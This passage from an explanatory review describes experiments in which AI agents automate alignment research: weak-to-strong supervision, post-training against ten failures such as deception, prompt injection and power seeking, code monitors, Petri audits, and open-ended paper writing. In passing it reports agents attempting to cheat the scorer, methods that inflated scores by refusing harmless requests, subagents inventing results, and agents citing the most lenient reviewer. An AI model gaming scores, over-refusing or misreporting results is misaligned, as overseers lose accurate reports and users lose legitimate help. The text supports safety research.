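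Anthropic instead suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas will work. The weak-to-strong results offer some support. EM Posterior has the most principled statistical reasoning of the five methods in the table, but it scored well below the top method, which is more convoluted. However, running many experiments can only replace taste if there is a reliable score for identifying the good ideas afterwards.

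### From chat to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues tested two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task on mathematics and code, allowing changes only to the hyperparameters. The method that had scored 0.97 reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

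The 0.94 result is arguably better evidence than the original 0.97 because the agents didn't develop the method on that task, so the method is unlikely to be merely exploiting peculiarities of the chat data. But the fall to 0.47 on code shows that its performance still depends on the task. Choosing new hyperparameters also requires a way to tell which settings work, which would be much harder without the correct answers.

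The other method failed on code because it relies heavily on the judgements the strong model makes before any training, and those are much less accurate on code than on mathematics. Correcting the weak model's labels with a source that is often wrong can easily make them worse. People could check for this in advance if they had even a small number of reliable answers in the new subject.

All these tests used the same two Qwen models. Wen and colleagues warn that methods found on small models may fail on larger ones, and that a search on small models may miss good ideas. For instance, directions that involved reinforcement learning mostly failed, perhaps because these models were too weak for them. Testing a method on a second pair of open models would be inexpensive and would help show how much its results depend on the task and how much on the models.

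### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers applied one of the agents' methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and data about which chat answers are more helpful. The best configuration improved the result on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

Reports of this trial disagree about which method failed. Anthropic's announcement describes the method that failed as the agents' most effective one, and Clark repeated this. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. However, the technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. If that is right, there is no reported production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

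Wen and colleagues explain the failure by the margins in the first step of EM Posterior. On the production data, the model barely preferred one answer to the other, so the method had little information with which to correct the labels. The arithmetic bears this out. In the example above, the strong model put the probability that A was better at 80%. If its margins carry no information, that probability is 50%, and the corrected value becomes

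(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

The teacher chose B, and B remains the more likely answer. With a prior of 50%, the teacher's choice remains the more likely answer in every pair, as long as the teacher is more likely to choose an answer when it is the better one. The method can then raise or lower the probability assigned to a label but can never reverse the label, so the student learns roughly what it would have learned from the original labels. The gain should therefore be close to zero.

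The explanation also fits the failure on code, where another method suffered because the strong model's initial judgements were poor. It doesn't explain why the margins were so weak. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked the question badly, since they had the model answer only "A" or "B" in a single token. A model that reasoned before choosing might have had clearer preferences. This is plausible, because Sonnet 4 is far more capable than a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and ought to judge chat answers better. But the pairs in production data may be closer in quality, or differ in matters of taste on which people also disagree, in which case better prompting would help much less. The researchers could distinguish these possibilities by letting the model reason first and checking its choices against reliable labels, but they have not reported doing so.

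The 0.5-point gain is also hard to interpret because converting it to a PGR requires knowing how much correct labels would have improved the model over its teacher. If that improvement were 20 points, half a point would be only 2.5% of the possible gain. If it were one point, half a point could be half of the possible gain, but the evaluation would have been too noisy to detect it.

Wen and colleagues explain this more broadly by saying that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with. One unsuccessful trial of one method is weak support for that, and the result of 0.94 on mathematics counts somewhat against it, at least for data. They propose having agents search on several datasets at once, so that a method that works on only one can't win. Chen and colleagues adopted this in their later study, where every method had to improve three to five benchmarks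 together.

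## Reducing ten alignment failures by post-training

Many common failings of language models are easier to score than weak-to-strong supervision. Benchmarks already exist for deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, so an agent can train a model and use them to check whether the failing has become rarer. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten such failings, one at a time. The agents found methods that reduced all ten, but the reductions varied widely and the models became somewhat worse at following instructions.

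### The A3 agent

Zhang and colleagues built a narrower loop five months earlier. Their agent, A3, starts from a single example of a model misbehaving and writes a hypothesis about the kind of prompt that causes it. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones with similar wording, then measures how often the model misbehaves on the harmful prompts and how often it wrongly refuses the harmless ones. It uses these results to propose new hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. After ten rounds, it has 50 or 60 hypotheses. It sets aside some of the most unusual for testing and trains the model on the rest.

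A3 mainly uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The agent chooses the hyperparameters and the mixture of harmful, harmless and general examples, and revises them across 30 attempts. On Qwen-2.5-7B, A3 reduced the score on a published sycophancy test from 68% to 42% and raised a political-neutrality score from 46% to 70%, while scores on two capability tests hardly changed.

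The results on Llama-3.1-8B were much weaker. This model quickly lost other abilities during training, so A3 spent 85% of the training budget on general examples, and the sycophancy rate fell by only a little over 2 points. The settings that Zhang and colleagues had tuned by hand for Qwen did far worse, cutting Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 46% to 12%. Settings that work on one model can badly damage another, which is a good reason to automate the tuning. Chen and colleagues let their agents choose the training method as well as the settings.

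### From literature survey to leaderboard

Before the loop begins, four agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survey the literature on the failure and on safety training in general. Each entry they write describes a method's main idea, when it should help, and the hyperparameters needed to reproduce it. The five research agents can add entries during the run.

At the start of a cycle, a research agent reads a briefing that defines the failure and lists the untrained model's score on each benchmark, but contains no test questions. The agent also reads the survey, the leaderboard and its own notes, searches the web, and ranks a few possible methods. It then describes the top-ranked method in a short paper that includes a motivation, at least five references, the training objective and the data, but no results. The scaffold freezes this text before training and later publishes it unchanged with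 the score.

One of these papers proposed a way to make a small Qwen model less sycophantic. The model answers a question, a scripted user doubts the answer and suggests another, and the model writes two replies, one that keeps to its answer and one that gives in. The agent planned to train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)])

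Here x is the conversation before the reply, y₊ is the reply that holds firm, and y₋ is the reply that gives in. π is a reply's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. The loss falls as training makes the firm reply more likely relative to the one that gives in, compared with the original model.

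A monitor based on Opus 4.8 then reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, has a larger model generate the training data, or takes training data from the agent itself or another frontier model. Without these rules, the agent could train the small model to imitate Claude. A second monitor checks that the paper describes the code accurately. If the agent edits approved code, the new version must be approved again.

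The approved program trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. A separate evaluator scores the result and returns only the totals. The agent posts these totals with its code for the other agents to build on. A further check after the runs flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat, none of which was a reported winner.

The short papers are also meant to help people understand what the agents did, but nobody will read all 1,601 closely. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes this problem in three case studies at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions. A fixed format with a stated motivation should help, but a clear description of each method still doesn't explain why a run went the way it did.

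### Why the score is a geometric mean

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method has closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This resembles performance gap recovered, with the untrained model in place of the weak teacher and a perfect score in place of the ceiling. A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 has closed 75% of the gap. The agents then try to raise the geometric mean over the three to five benchmarks for the failure:

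G = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

Suppose a method closes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 0.60, but the geometric mean is 0.42. Raising the weakest result from 0.1 to 0.2 would lift the geometric mean to 0.52, while raising the strongest from 0.9 to 1.0 would lift it only to 0.43. The ordinary average would rise by the same amount in both cases. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero, so an agent gains nothing from a method that works on only one kind of test.

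Chen and colleagues tested what happens without this protection. A team of agents that optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one of the main study's other two benchmarks and made the model worse on the other (−12%), but it still closed 69% of the gap on the held-out benchmark. Anyone checking only the held-out benchmark would therefore have approved a method that failed on two of the three main benchmarks, so success on one unseen benchmark is weaker evidence of a general fix than it may seem.

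They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the winning methods produced almost no average gain on tests they had not been optimised for. Some methods also raised their scores by making the model refuse more. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, and a separate limit on refusals disqualified the method.

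### What the capability check lets through

Every trained model also has to pass a capability check with three parts: 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions that a program can verify. The check disqualifies a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's.

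With samples of this size, a score has to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the two intervals separate. This rule is lenient because a direct test of the difference would flag a drop of about 10 points. All ten winning methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is small enough to pass the check, but a drop in all ten is very unlikely to be chance. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. MMLU scores did not fall much.

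The search may have encouraged these losses, because a loss that stays within the limit doesn't lower the agent's score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged, and the web version of their report says only that the methods "largely" preserve it. Anthropic's shorter announcement says Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. A developer would need a much larger test of instruction-following before using one of these methods.

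### Results on the ten failures

The table shows how much of the gap the best method for each failure closed on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
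| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
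| Hallucination | Makes claims that the given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

These percentages don't rank the failures by difficulty, because the models and benchmarks differ from row to row. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the small open model with the most room to improve. This suits a first test of the method but also makes large gains more likely. Each figure is also somewhat too high, because it is the best of many noisy scores.

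A low score on a single benchmark can also greatly reduce the geometric mean. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on a test of feedback and 33% on a test of personal advice. It must have closed only about 8% on the third benchmark, a test of factual answers, because the geometric mean was 26%. With results this uneven, the mean doesn't describe performance on any of the three benchmarks well.

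For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Each held-out benchmark has to measure the same mechanism as the original in a new setting. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction may need different fixes, for example, so the held-out benchmark for deception covers only lying under pressure. Some held-out benchmarks are much further from the originals than others. The one for prompt injection changes the setting to an agent that uses tools, while the one for power seeking uses other games from the same collection of text adventures.

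Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. The largest increase in size was for the method for reducing power seeking, which they tested on Llama-3.2-3B and then on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, a model from a different family. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on the details of one small model, although 14 billion parameters is still small for a language model.

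### Petri audits

A benchmark has fixed questions in a fixed format, so a method may improve the score without changing much else. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, avoids this by having a language model invent a situation that might bring out the failure. The language model then talks to the model under test for several turns, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with something harmful scores 8 or more. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge.

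The held-out benchmarks had been used to choose among the leading methods, so the audits were the more independent test. In audits of one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The same was true of the larger models.

The improvement is sometimes much smaller in audits than on the benchmarks. The winning method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, but in three-turn audits it lowered the average score only from 7.5 to about 5.7, so a lot of dishonesty remained. The method for prompt injection did much better, lowering the score from 8.7 to 2.1.

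For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods lower on the leaderboard. On deception, a method from the middle scored 5.4, no worse than the winner. The lowest-ranked deception method they audited scored 8.1, worse than no training, even though it improved slightly on every benchmark. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5, so nearly all of the benefit had come by that point. The agents may have learned all they could from these benchmarks, or the small models may be unable to get much safer in half an hour of training. Returns may also shrink at a steady rate, and four methods per failure are too few to tell. Still, anyone running such a loop should audit several methods along the way, because the later hours may improve only the benchmark scores.

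Versions of Claude wrote the methods, approved the code, invented the audit scenarios and judged the conversations. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training can make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of different people, so other versions may miss a mistake that one version makes. Some of the benchmarks partly protect against this by using fixed rules instead of a judge model. Repeating the audits with another company's model as judge would be an easy further check.

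### How closely the agents followed the literature

The agents mostly refined the dominant published approach to each failure. Over half of the 1,601 methods used supervised fine-tuning as their main training method, and 28% used preference optimisation. Only two used reinforcement learning, which is hard to fit into half an hour on one processor. The agents also responded to their results. On concealing uncertainty and jailbreaks, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation halfway through, when it began to score better.

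For example, the winning method for reducing deception refined consistency training, an approach already in the literature. When asked directly, Gemma-2-2B says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but it may repeat the mistake if a user asks it to continue a document that says the capital is Sydney. The agent first had the model answer plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when a prompt pressured it to answer differently.

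The agent saw that a model trained this way might learn to contradict everything it reads, so it built pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model learned to correct the first and continue the second, which it could do only by judging whether the statement was true. The agent also added examples with harmless formatting instructions that the model should follow. Even so, this was one of the five methods that lowered the model's IFEval score by 9.5 to 12 points.

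A separate experiment on sycophancy suggests that the training objective mattered more than the data. When Chen and colleagues allowed only supervised fine-tuning, the agents closed 6% of the gap with public datasets and 4.5% with any data they liked. They reached 19% when they could also use self-distillation. In a typical version, a frozen copy of the model reads the question without the user's opinion, and the model being trained sees the opinion but learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26%, mainly by also steering the copy's activations away from sycophancy to make it a better teacher. Each condition had only one run.

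This may explain why, in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, a Qwen model became more sycophantic after fine-tuning on data meant to reduce sycophancy, taken from a 2023 paper by Wei and others at Google. Chen and colleagues trace nearly all of their agents' sycophancy methods to the same paper, but those methods used the model's own answers and often a different objective.

The methods became more complex as each run went on, but this probably contributed little to the rising scores, because complexity had little to do with the score among methods from the same stage of a run. Larger training sets did not generally help either. Some of the winning methods may therefore contain parts that do nothing, which researchers could check by removing parts one at a time.

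In two runs, Chen and colleagues also forced the agents to be more original by rejecting any idea that a judge model rated too predictable. On sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the resulting model did worse in Petri audits. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed at 41% and the audit results were much better. One run per failure is too few to tell whether requiring novelty helps, but the agents could clearly produce less conventional methods when the scaffold required them.

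### Thirty ideas from human researchers

For comparison, 28 people with experience in technical AI safety (at least one year, 2.5 on average) submitted 30 ideas for reducing seven of the ten failures. Each person had published a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe the training objective and data, under the same rules as the agents, and a second expert reviewed every submission. They could use AI assistants to help find papers and write, but the ideas had to be their own. The research team then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds.

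The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On jailbreaks, the best of seven human ideas closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. On deception, the agents closed 82%, while two human ideas closed 51% and 68%, although the higher-scoring idea apparently failed the capability check. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

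On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130 over that time, not counting the processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. But the average includes failures on which every human idea scored zero, where the agents needed only one method that worked at all. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero and passed the capability check, the agents took 8.6 hours.

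As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is unfair to the people, who had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents could try about 150 methods and correct their mistakes. One badly chosen learning rate can make a method fail the capability check or leave one benchmark unimproved, and either gives a score of zero. On jailbreaks, the agents took 14.5 hours to pass the best human idea and had probably scored dozens of methods by then, so a good human idea may well have been better than a typical early idea from the agents.

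Anthropic reports that six researchers closed 20% of the deception gap on average, while the agents closed 85%. The agents' average uses the best result from each run, while the researchers' average uses single attempts, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in the quality of ideas. Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that people can choose the benchmarks, agents can find promising methods, and people can then refine those methods. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

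They also tested whether starting from human ideas would help. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement a human idea first and then improve it, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made the early methods more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

Both groups began with a survey of papers that people had written, and the agents' own ideas came largely from that literature, so this result doesn't show that human research is unnecessary. A person's written idea may add little when the agents can read the papers behind it, but it could help much more on a problem with few useful papers.

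### Ten failures at once

A fix for one failure can make another worse, and the separate runs would not have detected this. Chen and colleagues therefore had agents work on ten kinds of harm at once in two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The list was somewhat different and included self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance. For each model, twelve agents worked for a week, each with eight H100 processors, and Petri scored each attempt on 548 conversations.

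The ordinary geometric mean would have been too harsh here, because a single kind of harm with little room for improvement could reduce the whole score to zero. If a method improves m of the ten, the new score is

(m/10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ)^(1/m)

The best method scored 21.6% on the 32-billion-parameter model and 38.7% on the larger one. Average audit scores fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. Reducing one kind of harm showed little sign of increasing another.

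Improving safety conflicted with helpfulness. On the smaller model, one attempt scored 48%, more than twice the winner's score, but was disqualified because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. All the attempts that scored between these two failed for the same reason. The limit was strict, since the disqualified model's average rating for excessive refusal was only 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. Some developers might accept that for the additional safety. An agent can search within such a limit, but people have to decide how much helpfulness to give up.

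Petri was also no longer an independent test in these runs, because the agents were optimising its score.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains Claude Opus 4.8

In the last experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. The agent could create training data but not change the training method.

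Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources, and training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% of the gap in the released version of Opus 4.8.

This result is more encouraging than the trial by Wen and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4, which found no clear gain. It shows that a small dataset can greatly improve the audit scores of a large, partly trained model, but not that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's alignment training, which has to cover far more than these ten failures. The agent was also optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, and the result is the best of more than 50 attempts. A comparison with the released model would be much fairer on new audits that the agent had not optimised for.

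The announcement calls the winning dataset "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than the production procedure, a claim the full report doesn't make. The report instead compares the dataset with published training pipelines for other models, which used between 300,000 and 1.4 million preference comparisons. The production procedure and those pipelines all had broader aims than the dataset, so neither comparison measures how much data they would need for the same job.

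The two models are also so close in ability that the trial provides little evidence about whether a model could align a much stronger successor. Developers often continue with reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive that training.

They expect the loop to slow down on harder failures. An agent can try hundreds of methods when training takes 30 minutes and the benchmarks are ready, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and others may be so rare that no benchmark exists for them. Capability research may keep its quick feedback for longer, so automated alignment work could improve steadily and still fall behind.

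## Research questions that come without a score

In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced all ten failures, but they received a benchmark score after every attempt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model two open research questions and asked for papers good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did almost all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections.

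### Two questions from unpublished papers

Some developers have tested research agents by submitting agent-written papers to ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

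Kirgis and colleagues propose a "shadow evaluation". They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. The study used two questions from NeurIPS 2026 submissions, and each submission has authors who also co-authored the study. Those co-authors wrote the questions without hinting at an approach and helped set the budgets.

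The Personas question, from a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, is itself safety research. A model's persona is its stable pattern of behaviour, and it can influence whether the model games its reward or takes actions nobody approved. The agent had to find out whether a persona breaks down into traits that people can control by changing the model's weights. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_formal for the weights after training on formal text, the difference Δ_formal = θ_formal − θ₀ is a direction that should make the model more formal. Adding several such directions should then combine the traits:

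θ = θ₀ + a·Δ_formal + b·Δ_cheerful

If the traits are independent, changing *a* should affect formality but not cheerfulness. The agent also had to test whether the traits affect some behaviour it hadn't trained for.

The TabPFN question, from the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables, such as clinical or financial records. These models use labelled examples to predict the labels of new rows without further training. If the new rows differ from the examples, accuracy may fall without anybody noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that works without the correct labels and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data changes harmlessly. The alarm also had to exploit something specific to this type of model.

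Each agent had a virtual machine, web access, $3,000 for model use and separate GPU credits. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different developers. A subagent that saw only the finished paper reviewed it, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers intervened three times, to patch a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

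### Engineering

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Other evidence suggests that agents have become good at this part of research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a paper doesn't require deciding which experiment to run.

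The agents were less reliable at following instructions over several days. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent was instructed to use its paid credit for the best reviewing tool but never did.

### Choosing the experiments

The agents began with good ideas, which the original authors recognised as similar to their own early approaches. The agents then tested these ideas on small datasets, many of them synthetic or written by hand, and gave up on the ideas too easily.

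The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and worked down, which makes a weak test especially harmful. If the best idea is right but the test is so small that it would detect the effect only 30% of the time, the agent will discard that idea in seven runs out of ten and move on to a less interesting one. A research loop's keep-or-discard rule also throws away good changes, but a loop that makes hundreds of attempts may find a similar change later.

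The Personas agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but after five hours it dropped two of them because the first had produced some positive results. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in pilot runs and had tried to prevent it. Their rule that the agent must explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, made little difference.

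David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and its results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten. It mostly measured a trait by counting words from a list, so a model trained on cheerful text would score as more cheerful just by repeating its vocabulary. Africa also suspected that the agent failed to produce the harmful behaviours it set out to study largely because the training sets were small.

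### Interpreting the results

After its detectors failed, the TabPFN agent concluded that a model's internal signals give no advantage in detecting harmful changes. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, though he wrote that in his experience the signals the agent tried don't work. So the experimental results may well have been right, and the mistake was generalizing from a handful of failures.

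The agent proposed a simpler alarm that uses only the model's confidence in its predictions. Nguyen recognised this as an existing method or part of one. The alarm's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful change above a harmless one, was 0.76 on synthetic changes and 0.60 on real ones, compared with 0.50 for chance.

The Personas agent had one result that interested its reviewer, Africa. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent trained a model on only the style of such answers, and the model adopted the style without the harmful behaviour. Africa found this significant because it goes against what people would expect from emergent misalignment, but the agent's own AI reviewer called the result "close to definitional", since the training text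 was harmless.

The table shows the scores that the original authors gave.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

### Noticing that something is wrong

The agents were fairly good at catching individual errors. When a replication seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and withdraw them when the evidence contradicted them. Late in its run, the Personas agent compared its method with a rival that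 steers the model's activations, using the same training budget for both, and the result overturned its headline claim.

The agents were much worse at noticing that a whole project had failed. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised most of the objections that the human reviewers later made. For example, it told the TabPFN agent that a null result over six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that there is no advantage. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, usually responding by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat. In their final reports, both agents also cited the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

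Neither agent started again, although each had enough of its token budget left to do so. The Personas agent used just over a third of its budget and the TabPFN agent used 40%. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the task may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth writing up. The co-authors disagree about whether to call the underlying problem a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on one view.

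If an AI reviewer could reliably judge research, its judgments could serve as a score for open questions, and developers could train agents on that score. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because the AI reviewers kept rejecting bad papers. But they point out that they had no good papers for comparison, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

### The run with GPT-5.6 Sol

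Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the problem. They kept the time and token budgets the same. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the scaffold made the agent continue.

This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had spent most of it before it began to test a candidate on a larger scale. With only a few hundred dollars left for writing, it produced a paper with badly formatted figures and no appendices. The experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues found no new contribution. They give no conference-style scores for this paper, so the comparison with the Opus run is rough.

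The GPT-5.6 Sol agent chose its data somewhat better than the Opus agent, finding a real dataset whose distribution had shifted where the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

A different scaffold might still help. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done. Reasoning did help, since pilot runs without it produced much worse papers.

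### How much two rejections can show

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put that in a real review. Missing that point isn't a fair reason to mark the agent's paper down. But his objections to the word lists and the hand-picked traits would apply whoever had written the paper, and the agent's own reviewer had raised them too.

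Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They published the reviews, and other experts can check the judgement on at least the Personas paper, because its original is now public. They acknowledge that six days is much less time than the original authors had. But both Opus agents left most of their token budget unused, so more time alone would probably not have fixed these papers.

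Kirgis and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from the AI Village, where poor data selection was also a main failure when agents took on an open-ended post-training project. They plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

Agents may already be better at small research decisions than at large ones. *When AI builds itself* compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the human's, according to the news aggregator gentic.news. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is consistent with the two rejections, because an agent can choose sensible next steps for days in a project it should have abandoned on the first day.

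### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

In September 2026, both companies published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves out most of what Kirgis and colleagues tested, because their agents had to define their own tasks.

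OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from its researchers, including only tasks whose outcome could be established. It estimated each task's difficulty by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Tasks of several days probably needed more help, since OpenAI says the need for steering grows with complexity.

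By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

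Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find the problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the solution alone.

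Anthropic rated its AI research and development from internal records such as Slack messages. It put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It rated more than 90% of the August work AL3 or above, and none AL5.

The scale on which Claude "leads" a quarter of Anthropic's research describes how people and AI divide a task, not how open the question is. "Leads" therefore doesn't mean that Claude chooses the direction of that research. An agent that repairs a training program from a one-line request could count as leading. The agents of Kirgis and colleagues also did most of the work from a high-level prompt, but they wrote poor papers.

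Anthropic estimated that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the power for research that AI carried out. The Business Times reports that Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true shares may be higher.

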